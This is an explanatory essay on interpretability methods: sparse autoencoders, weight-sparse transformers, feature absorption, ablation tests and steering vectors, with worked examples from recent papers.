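They then turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn by minimising reconstruction error instead of next-token loss, so training doesn't favour merging features in the same way. They looked for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality but found none satisfactory, so they combined manual inspection, firing rates, reconstruction error and tests on toy models.

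Many later autoencoders were designed to improve the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations on each input, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets activations below a threshold to zero. Both can improve the trade-off, but this is evidence of better features only if the argument from sparsity is right.

### Transformers with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, training is less able to spread one feature over many neurons.

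"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix were set to zero, with the limit tightening gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A milder limit on activations allowed about one in four to be nonzero.

They then measured how much of each model was necessary for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient circuit as follows:

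1. Attach a switch to every node, where a node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream.
2. When a switch is off, mean-ablate its node.
3. Train the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes still on. A switch that jumps from off to on has no useful gradient, so use the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
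4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that achieves a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
5. Count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Ablating only the nodes in the circuit sharply reduced the models' performance on the tasks. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its general performance improved and its circuits shrank.

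The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

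The circuit for nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. These successful predictions are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit because they test the whole network on new inputs.

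Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple. A small circuit shows that one task needs few nodes, but those nodes may also do other things. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. One node in this circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even across the whole training distribution. But in circuits for more complex tasks, several nodes often shared a concept and also did other work, though less than in dense models.

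Making the activations sparser improved the combination of performance and circuit size up to a point, then made it worse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so this method is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

To partly get around this, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. They changed a node for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used the map to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

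### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

A model may not need special training to have small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline because they took the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of the activations of its neurons.

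The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like" it should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. Each pair differed only in whether the noun that the verb must agree with was singular or plural.

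Let m be the score (logit) the model gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the incorrect one. The faithfulness of a circuit is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m in the full model − m with everything ablated)

If m is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.65 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.9. Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, so the ideal value is 0.

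Ablating every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance from gradients and kept the highest-ranking ones. They compared two estimation methods, Integrated Gradients and RelP. Integrated Gradients moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient of m over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold for the sentence in question, then multiplies the change in activation by a single gradient.

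Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of latents. With RelP, the two were about the same size, and about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The measured size of a circuit therefore depends on the method used to find it, and it is hard to rule out that a smaller circuit would be enough.

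This result weakens one argument for sparse autoencoders. If small circuits are evidence that latents are the right components, they are equally good evidence for neurons, and neurons have no reconstruction error. Other researchers found that a language model can do without most of its weak neuron activations, and a replication extended this result to 23 models. But a circuit with few neurons can still have complex wiring. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

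They also studied how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Changing the group for the general concept of a state did not alter the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This shows that individual neurons can clearly affect a task, but not what else those neurons do.

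### Feature splitting

The number of latents in a dictionary affects which features it appears to contain. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three for base64, and with 16,384 there were many more, a pattern called feature splitting.

Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another to digits. The third responded to strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first. These were real distinctions among strings that a single latent had covered in the smaller dictionary.

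Splitting can be harmless. A dictionary with separate latents for a capital L and a small l describes the same text in finer detail than a dictionary with one latent for both. But because features can split and researchers choose the number of latents, a dictionary cannot establish how many features a model has. A larger dictionary can also have lower firing rates simply because it divides the same inputs among more latents.

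### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a more damaging effect, in which a latent for a general feature fails to activate on particular examples of it. This happens when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child.

Suppose the model represents the parent with a direction p and the child with a direction c, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. On the word "short", the activation vector is p + c. An accurate dictionary has one latent for each feature:

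- On "short", both latents are active at 1. The L0 is 2 and the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations, is also 2.
- On any other word that starts with S, only the parent latent is active, so the penalty is 1.

A second dictionary keeps the parent latent but replaces the child's direction with (p + c)/√2, which also has length one:

- On "short", the second latent alone reproduces p + c exactly, with an activation of √2. The L0 is 1 and the penalty is about 1.41.
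- On any other word that starts with S, nothing changes.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. The latent for "short" has absorbed part of the parent feature, and the "starts with S" latent no longer activates on the word "short".

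This works only because the child never occurs without its parent. If it did, the second dictionary would need a negative activation on the parent latent to reproduce c alone, and ReLU does not allow negative activations. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one feature occurred only alongside another.

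Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's positive results that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds.) Yet this latent was not active on "short", while a latent for that word was. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to give the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect.

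To measure how common absorption is, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on labelled activations for each first letter. They counted a case as absorption when the probe correctly identified the letter, the usual latents for that letter were inactive, and a single other latent had a component along the letter's direction and had by far the largest effect when ablated. Every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B, showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature.

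Absorption is a problem for the argument from sparsity because the sparser description is less accurate. The tests in the previous section could easily miss it. Every input that activates the "starts with S" latent may start with S, so those inputs belong together, and the exceptions are inputs that start with S but do not activate it. Someone using a latent with this problem to monitor a model for deception could miss particular kinds of deception without knowing it. Some researchers have tried to improve on sparsity alone by adding a penalty on interactions when training crosscoders, which are autoencoders that cover several layers at once.

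### Sparse dictionaries for random networks

If sparse, interpretable latents reveal what a network has learned, an untrained network should not have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

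- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (each token's starting vector) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token appeared

All the autoencoders were TopK with k = 32, so the L0 was 32 for every version of the model. In the largest model, each dictionary had 262,144 latents, so the average firing rate was about 0.012% whether the model was trained or random. Sparsity alone therefore could not distinguish trained models from random ones.

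The main test was whether the latents were interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each latent after seeing texts that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new texts were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as latents from trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar. The gap between random and trained models was clearer in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues. After shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, they found many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the rest.

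The explanation may be that text is already sparse. Suppose a token's starting vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties of the text and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few active properties in new directions. An autoencoder could therefore recover these properties from a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

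Heap and colleagues did find one measure that differed between trained and random models: the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while latents from random models mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues recommend using such measures and routinely comparing results with a random network. But the control also had high entropy, so the measure is useful only for latents already known to be interpretable.

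*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar test to the autoencoder instead of the model, comparing ordinary autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values throughout training. When a classifier used the five best latents for a concept, the partly random autoencoders scored only 3–8% lower. Good classifier results are therefore weak evidence that the learned directions match the model's own features.

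### Words with more than one meaning

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, directly tested whether sparser dictionaries separate meanings better. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth.

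Using GPT-2 small, Minegishi and colleagues found the latent most active on the shared word in each sentence. Ideally, the two sentences should have the same top latent when the word's meanings match and different ones when they do not. The team calculated precision, recall and F1, treating "same latent" as a positive result, as well as specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that had different top latents.

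Ordinary ReLU autoencoders had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the last two were designed for a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Specificity tended to be higher in the later layers of the model, where both L0 and reconstruction error were worse. Larger dictionaries were more accurate, but only up to about 64 times the size of the model's activation vector.

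These results suggest that the usual trade-off is a poor guide to how well a dictionary separates meanings, but a useless dictionary can do well on some of the scores. A dictionary with the same top latent for every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. One that picked its top latent at random would have a specificity of almost 1, as Minegishi and colleagues point out. Accuracy is safer, since both dictionaries would get about 0.5. The TopK autoencoders were also not very sparse, with 96 to 384 latents active at a time.

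A word with several meanings is also different from a component with several features. A latent that responds to the word "space" in every context might represent the word itself, which is a single feature, but this test would count it as a failure whenever the meanings differed. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that the most active latent sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning.

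### Sparsity as a filter

Defenders of sparse methods can accept most of this evidence. Heap and colleagues describe the common measures as useful but insufficient, and they do not argue that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. On this view, sparsity helps researchers find a manageable list of candidate features, and other tests then show which ones the model uses.

Bricken and colleagues' work on Arabic script follows this pattern. About 81% of the tokens that activated one latent were in Arabic script, rising to 98% for its strongest activations. Setting the latent to zero made the model's predictions of Arabic script worse, which is evidence that the model uses this pattern in the text. This evidence was independent because the autoencoder learned only from the activations, without any information about how the rest of the model used them. More broadly, a language model given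 a description of what activates a latent correctly predicted which tokens the latent makes more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

These tests used a one-layer model, where a latent affects the output almost directly. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel its effect. The tests also cover only the candidates that the sparse method supplies. Chanin and colleagues found that the latent for "short" carried a second feature because they already had a probe for "starts with S". Without a list of features to look for, researchers could confirm that a latent matters to the model without noticing what it has absorbed.

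## The view that a component must play one causal role

Some researchers define a monosemantic component as one that plays a single role in the model's computation. They identify that role by changing the component and observing the effect on the output, because neither the inputs that activate a component nor its firing rate shows how the rest of the network uses its activation.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defends a version of this view. It distinguishes five criteria that researchers use when they call a component monosemantic:

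1. The component is active on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. Its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language.
4. It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
5. It does not divide into smaller components.

The paper argues that only two conditions, close to the last two on this list, make a component monosemantic. The component must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe properties that make a component easier for people to understand.

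Coherent inputs and reliable detection are most naturally treated as evidence that a component plays one causal role. Coherent inputs suggest that one property activates the component, but the "John" neuron has a single effect despite its unrelated inputs. Reliable detection shows that the component carries information about a concept, though the network may not use that information. A short description is mainly a convenience, since a variable the model uses might take a page to describe.

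### Testing the definition

Under this definition, the neuron in the earlier example that is on for both A and B counts as monosemantic, because later layers receive only one variable from it, "A or B". Splitting the neuron into an A part and a B part would help to explain why it activates, but not how it affects later layers. Bricken and colleagues treat this neuron as polysemantic, but someone who cares only about its effects could reasonably disagree.

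Whether a component passes the test also depends on the explanation's level of detail. In the earlier example of saloons, lorries and buses, the neuron corresponds to one variable if the explanation is about vehicles. But suppose its activation is higher for buses, and later layers use the difference to predict the word "passengers". A finer explanation would then have to treat buses separately. At a coarse enough level, even a whole layer corresponds to one variable, such as "what the text is about". Researchers need to choose the level before they run the test, because otherwise they could make any failed component pass by describing it more coarsely.

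*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, says that the choice of components depends on the goals of a study. Two researchers with different goals could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same neuron and both be right. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, researchers can check a component's role directly only when they know all the concepts and which components represent them, which is possible with synthetic data but not with real language models. A human concept may also involve several units. In all three models that *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* examined, combinations of units matched human concepts much better than the best single unit did.

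A further objection is that whether a component plays one causal role depends on which variables the researcher chooses. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a forum post about causal inference in general, argues that researchers always choose their variables from an almost unlimited range, and can only state their choice and test some of its consequences. In the French-and-code network, for example, neurons n₁ and n₂ are polysemantic relative to French (p) and code (q), because their activations are proportional to p + q and p − q. But if a researcher chose s = p + q and d = p − q as the variables instead, each neuron would correspond to exactly one of them.

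Experiments can give a reason to prefer p and q over n₁ and n₂. Suppose one of the model's tasks depends only on p and another only on q. Setting n₁ to zero changes the network's reading of p from p to (p − q)/2 and distorts q in the same way, which harms both tasks. Removing the diagonal direction for p harms only the task that depends on p. Researchers still choose the variables, but the network's behaviour makes some choices much more useful than others.

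### How an ablation test works

An ablation test of this kind involves choosing the component to remove, the value to put in its place, the tasks to measure, a control, and a score.

Researchers can also replace a component's activation with its activation on another input, instead of zero or an average, which allows a more precise test. In *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, Huang applied this method to ten neurons in GPT-2 small that seemed to respond to prepositions. If such a neuron passes to later layers only whether a word is a preposition, replacing its activation on "under" with its activation on "with" should make no difference. Huang compared these matched replacements with random ones on 10,000 short texts.

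The results depended on how Huang measured the damage. Matched swaps changed the model's output probabilities less than random swaps did for all ten neurons, as the theory predicts. But when Huang measured the loss, the results were erratic, and for two neurons the random swaps lowered it. The loss depends only on the probability of the word that came next, which damage to a neuron can raise by accident, while a measure of change in the whole distribution counts every shift.

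The control is usually a random group of the same size from the same layer. Removing 50 neurons will often lower accuracy more than removing five, whatever the neurons represent, so a drop means little without this comparison.

At least two tasks are necessary, because a component whose removal harms French might be equally important for everything else. Even if removing part A harms French and leaves code intact, French may simply be the more fragile task, which any damage would affect first. Neuroscientists who study brain injuries therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only one task and removing part B harms only the other. Here are invented results for two networks:

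| | Network 1: French | Network 1: code | Network 2: French | Network 2: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Part A removed | 52% | 87% | 52% | 87% |
| Part B removed | 86% | 55% | 60% | 55% |

Network 1 shows a double dissociation. In Network 2, removing part B harms both tasks, so only part A looks specialised.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this pattern into a number, the double dissociation index:

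DDI = max( min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the intended drops, the losses in accuracy on each task when the researchers remove the part that should matter for it. The unintended drops, c₁ and c₂, are the losses when they remove the other part. In Network 1, the intended drops are 0.38 and 0.35 and the unintended drops are 0.04 and 0.03, so the index is 0.35 − 0.04 = 0.31. In Network 2, the largest unintended drop is 0.30, and the index is only 0.05. Because the formula uses the smaller intended drop and the larger unintended one, a single strong effect cannot produce a high score.

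### Early tests on neurons and weights

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether groups of neurons in image classifiers do separate jobs. They clustered neurons by the weights between them or by the correlations between their activations. They then removed one cluster's neurons from one layer at a time, by setting all weights into and out of those neurons to zero, and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

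More clusters than expected ranked among the most damaging groups. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, the typical cluster was also more important than the typical random group, but in ResNet18 it was slightly less important.

Hod and colleagues also measured whether removing a cluster harmed some image classes more than others. The gap between the most and least affected classes was typically smaller for clusters than for random groups, in every network they lesioned. So the clusters were not devoted to particular classes, but they may still have had specialised functions, since a group that detects fur or curved edges would be useful for many classes. In most of the networks, a single artificial image could also activate a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related things.

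Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for specialised weights instead of specialised neurons. Two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights. Csordás and colleagues froze a trained network, attached an on-off switch to every weight, and trained the switches to keep only the weights necessary for one task. They then reversed the switches to remove exactly those weights and tested what the rest of the network could do.

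In one experiment, a network had to compute the last two digits of two sums, a + b and c + d. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a state from each step to the next. Removing the weights for a + b cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left the other at 100%. Removing the weights for c + d cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left a + b at 99%. These figures give an index of 0.97, close to perfect, although both parts perform the same operation. A double dissociation is therefore evidence that two tasks use separate parts of a network, but those parts may have the same function.

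Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network learned addition twice because sending numbers from different places to one shared adder is hard to learn. When they trained networks to add or multiply the same inputs, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. Overall, weight sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation.

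Csordás and colleagues also found weights that mattered for only one class in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When they removed the weights that mattered only for airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found little sign of class-specific clusters in a classifier trained on the same photographs. The two results are compatible because a network can look specialised or unspecialised depending on which parts researchers remove. Csordás's team searched for class-specific weights, while Hod's team grouped neurons into clusters without using the class labels.

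### Separating tasks by changing the axes

Saha and colleagues go further, arguing that a network may have separate parts for separate tasks even if every neuron contributes to every task, because the parts may be subspaces that do not line up with individual neurons.

They begin with a layer's activation vector h and multiply it by a matrix Q. They then divide the resulting numbers into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and a residual for everything else:

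z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

They try three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the one before:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if different neurons serve different tasks.
- A rotation can mix neurons but preserves all lengths and angles. It would separate French from code in the earlier example, where the two directions are perpendicular.
- An invertible map can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches. If French has the direction (1, 0) and code has (0.5, 0.87), no rotation can give each its own axis. An invertible map can, by computing p = h₁ − 0.58h₂ and q = 1.15h₂.

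Saha and colleagues train Q together with two simple readouts, one of which must perform task A from z_A alone and the other task B from z_B alone. To test the result, they run the original network on new trials. At every step, they apply Q, set one block to zero and convert the vector back with Q⁻¹ before the network continues.

Their main experiments used recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned eleven tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network sees a stimulus and must indicate the opposite direction. In another, it sees two stimuli and must indicate the direction of the stronger one. Some of the networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. For these two tasks, the dissociation index was:

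| Division of the network | tanh | softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Best permutation found | 0.08 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Invertible map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, so even dividing the network by units worked well. In the tanh networks, only 30% of units were this selective, and no division by units separated the tasks, although the networks had largely separate subspaces for them. Both activation functions give the network a privileged basis, so having one evidently does not guarantee that individual units specialise.

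The index is hard to compare across tasks because accuracy usually can't fall much below chance. In these tasks, a response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random directions would be correct about 20% of the time. A network that starts at just over 95% can therefore lose about 0.75 in accuracy, unless the ablation makes it systematically wrong. This makes 0.73 close to the maximum and 0.47 roughly 60% of it.

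The separation was also incomplete in a second experiment, in which ten tanh networks received noisy information about motion and colour, along with a signal for which of the two to report. Neither units nor rotations separated the two decisions, but an invertible map did:

| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
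| Residual | 72% | 72% |

These averages imply an index of about 0.28, out of a possible 0.37 for a choice between two answers. Removing the residual harmed both decisions about equally, so the network also depends on activity outside both subspaces.

### Could the method create the separation?

A flexible enough map might separate any two tasks, and a high index would then reflect the map more than the network. Using new trials (500 for each task) reduces one version of this problem, because a map that had only memorised its training examples would be unlikely to work on them. But Saha and colleagues also saved the map every 100 rounds of training and kept the version with the largest intended drops in accuracy, so this procedure favours maps that do well on part of the index.

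In the motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Among the controls, random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. These comparisons rule out the possibility that any flexible map would score as well. The controls are fairly easy to beat, however, since a random subspace, or one trained on meaningless answers, may contain little that the network needs for either task.

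Overlapping tasks are a harder test because a map can find activity that matters for both tasks and still fail to separate them. Saha and colleagues paired the task of picking the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with another that adds distracting stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052, compared with 0.47 or more for the unrelated tasks. This is good evidence that the method does not separate tasks that share most of their computation.

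The case is weaker for larger models. For these, Saha and colleagues measured which inputs had similar vectors in each subspace, and they leave ablation of the content subspace to future work. Their abstract, however, describes using ablation to separate content from style in vision models and syntax from meaning in language models. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as were its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. With a permutation, the ratio was 1.1. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the model uses them separately.

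Shuffling the content and style labels removed the effect, so the map had not simply imposed arbitrary labels on the images. But this control does not test whether the separation comes from the model's training. As with sparse autoencoders, a network with random weights might preserve enough of the images' structure to give a similar result.

### What ablation can miss

Removing a component may do no harm because another component carries the same information. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 on French text, and a later layer predicts a French word whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, but removing both stops the layer from predicting French words. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Hod and colleagues avoid this problem only in an idealised network, where each sub-task is necessary and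 exactly one group of neurons performs it.

A backup component is even harder to find because it becomes active only after the main one fails. If an earlier layer supplies a French signal f and the main component has activation a, a backup could compute ReLU(f − a). It would output zero while a equals f, so it would look useless in the intact network, but it would replace the missing signal if someone set a to zero.

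Even without a backup, the rescaling in many transformers partly compensates for a loss. For example, a residual-stream vector of (3, 4) has length 5. Removing the first entry leaves (0, 4), and rescaling to the original length gives (0, 5). The remaining signal has grown by a quarter, so the measured effect combines the loss of one signal with the strengthening of another.

Redundancy seems to be common. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a language model got a fact wrong. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that the latents with the largest share of total activation tend to be the most redundant, meaning that other latents have nearly the same direction. Removing one such latent may leave much of its effect in place.

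Saha and colleagues found a single direction in the activity of each motion-and-colour network that predicted almost perfectly whether the network had to report motion or colour. Removing this direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks need this information to do the task, so it must also be present elsewhere in their activity. The networks could also do without the directions for motion and colour, even though each predicted about three-quarters of the variation in its variable.

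### What ablation can distort

Ablation can also do too much damage. In the motion-and-colour experiment, Saha and colleagues set part of the activity to zero at each of a trial's 50 steps. Each altered state affects the next, so the network may end up in conditions that never occur in normal use. This general disruption would probably harm both decisions, so it is reassuring that colour accuracy barely changed when they removed the motion subspace. A removal that harms every task is harder to interpret, because the component might be important for all of them or later steps might be unable to handle the replacement value.

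A network's wrong answers can show how it failed, which accuracy alone does not. When Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights for addition and then gave the networks multiplication problems, a feedforward network tended to output the sum, so it had lost multiplication but could still add. An LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that the two operations were more entangled in it.

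The choice of tasks limits every result. Saha and colleagues' networks had learned eleven tasks, but each index covers only two. A subspace that matters for indicating the opposite direction, but not for comparing stimuli, could still be necessary for several of the other nine tasks. It would then not be specific to the first task. For the same reason, a block that represents two features could pass every test a researcher happens to run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that an intervention can establish cause and effect in the cases tested without allowing researchers to predict how the model will behave in others.

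### One direction with four effects

Instead of removing a component, researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. For example, a steering vector might make the model's answers more negative in tone. Even if it does so reliably, the direction may not represent negativity.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample. The hypothesis is that directions in a model's activations correspond to the concepts it uses. People who use it usually also assume that a stronger signal means more of the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt trained one steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also trained two vectors that each produce one task, but whose sum produces an unrelated third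 task.

A few ordinary neurons are enough to produce such effects. If a is the strength of a direction, three neurons in a later layer can together compute

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

This is 0 when a is below 1, rises to 1 when a is 2, and is 0 again when a is 3 or more. Another three neurons could respond only to strengths between 4 and 6 and affect a completely different behaviour. Sums can work similarly. If two directions have strengths a and b, the neurons ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1) respond to the first direction alone, the second alone, and both together.

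An obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, since he used training to find directions with these properties and the model may never produce them by itself at the necessary strengths. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders, or from the difference between two averages, are no more natural, and he invites critics to define "natural" precisely. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when examples of a behaviour shift the model's activations in similar directions, which suggests that some behaviours have a consistent direction.

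Measuring which strengths a component reaches on ordinary text would partly answer Hewitt's challenge. If a neuron's activation stays between 0 and 2, an unrelated effect at an activation of 50 has little bearing on its role in the model. Hewitt's result shows that a direction's effect at one strength need not hold at others, but it does not show how often effects change with strength in the components that a model uses.

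Other evidence suggests caution about inferring what a vector represents from what it does. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. The vectors may not contain the concepts, or the autoencoder's latents may be a poor guide to them.

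Ablation has the same limitation as steering at a single strength, because it compares a component's usual activation with only one replacement value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on French text and 5 on computer code, and later layers respond differently to the two levels. Setting the neuron to zero would harm both tasks without revealing that they depend on different levels. A researcher would have to try several values within the neuron's normal range and measure each task separately to find this out. Testing one component at a time this way would still miss the third task in Hewitt's pair of vectors, since each vector has one clear effect by itself and the third task appears only when both are present.

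## The view that separate components should interact little

If two components of a network do separate jobs, changing one should have the same effect whether or not the other has changed. The effect of changing both should therefore equal the sum of their separate effects, and few strong connections should run between them. On this view, a large interaction suggests that two components belong to one mechanism, and a small one suggests that researchers can study each component in isolation.

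This kind of evidence captures effects that tests miss when they change one component at a time. For example, comparing the joint effect of Hewitt's two steering vectors with their separate effects would reveal the third task.

### Measuring an interaction

Let f be any measurable output of a network, such as its score for a particular word. For two components A and B,

interaction = f(both) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither)

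The interaction between A and B equals the effect of adding A when B is present, minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) applies this formula to a model's inputs. In a model that judges whether a review is positive, for example, the words "not" and "good" should interact, because "not" reverses the effect of "good". The same formula works for components inside a network.

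Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 from A when A is present and an input of 1 from B when B is present. Its activation is ReLU(a + b + bias), and the interaction depends on the bias:

| Bias | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

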